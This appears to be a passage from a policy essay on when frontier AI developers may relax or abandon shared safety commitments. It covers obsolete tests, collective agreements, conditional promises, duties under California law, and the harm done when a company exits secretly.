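A standard can become obsolete because the danger has passed or because the standard has become too weak. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a delayed model could exploit, continuing the delay protects nobody. Stopping isn't unfair, because everyone else can stop too, and the people who received the promise have little reason not to release the developer from it. But if a test is obsolete because every new model can pass it, including dangerous ones, the developer should switch to a test that works, because it promised the test to assure people that its models were safe. A company that wants to save money may confuse these situations, so an outsider should confirm which one it is in. The company must keep following its existing legal framework until it has changed that framework.

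If all the participants agree to relax a standard, none of them can complain of unfairness or a broken promise, but the public still can. Six developers that agree to drop a standard save $90 million a year between them, and the people they put at risk have no say in the agreement. Relaxing a standard together is a good option when there is more protection than needed, as long as the developers keep a safety margin that a regulator or independent auditor has checked. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements between companies from competition law, but the exemption shouldn't cover agreements to be less safe.

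The case is harder when other developers have already left and the protection has failed. Suppose a standard needs four developers and only two still comply. Their compliance achieves little, and they have little duty of fairness to continue when most of the others aren't contributing. A promise that was conditional on the others has lapsed. An unconditional promise to the public still holds, although the burden of doing something useless might be the kind of special justification that Scanlon allows for breaking it. If one of the two stops, the rivals that left can hardly complain, but the other remaining developer can, because a new attempt to reach four would need three more developers instead of two. Before leaving, a company could announce that it will stop complying in six months unless two others return. Security against theft is different, because each careful developer still lowers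 the risk after others have left. The company's legal duties continue in either case.

A company that no longer builds dangerous models has the strongest reason to stop complying, but it may still have old ones. It needs to guard the weights of any model that could help someone make a weapon until it deletes them. California's law defines a frontier developer as one that *has* trained a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing one. A company that has stopped training therefore remains subject to the main duties while its revenue stays above $500 million. Its promise to test new models requires nothing if it has no new models. It should announce the change so that others stop counting it. If five of six developers comply and one of the five stops building such models, four of the remaining five comply, compared with four of six if it keeps building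 them but stops complying.

Finally, a company might quietly stop complying because it believes enough others still comply. If it is right, its exit may do no immediate harm. But it still relies on others to carry a burden it no longer shares, and if it promised to comply, it has broken that promise without asking to be released. In California, a large developer that did this would be violating its published framework, and claiming to follow the framework would be a separate violation.

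Secrecy also makes other developers' decisions more dangerous. Suppose six developers comply with a standard that needs four, and two of them secretly leave. A third then wants to leave, so it gives notice and checks the latest audit, which shows five other compliers, one more than the standard needs. Only three others remain, so the protection fails when the third developer leaves. It acted carefully, and it would have stayed if the first two had been open about leaving.
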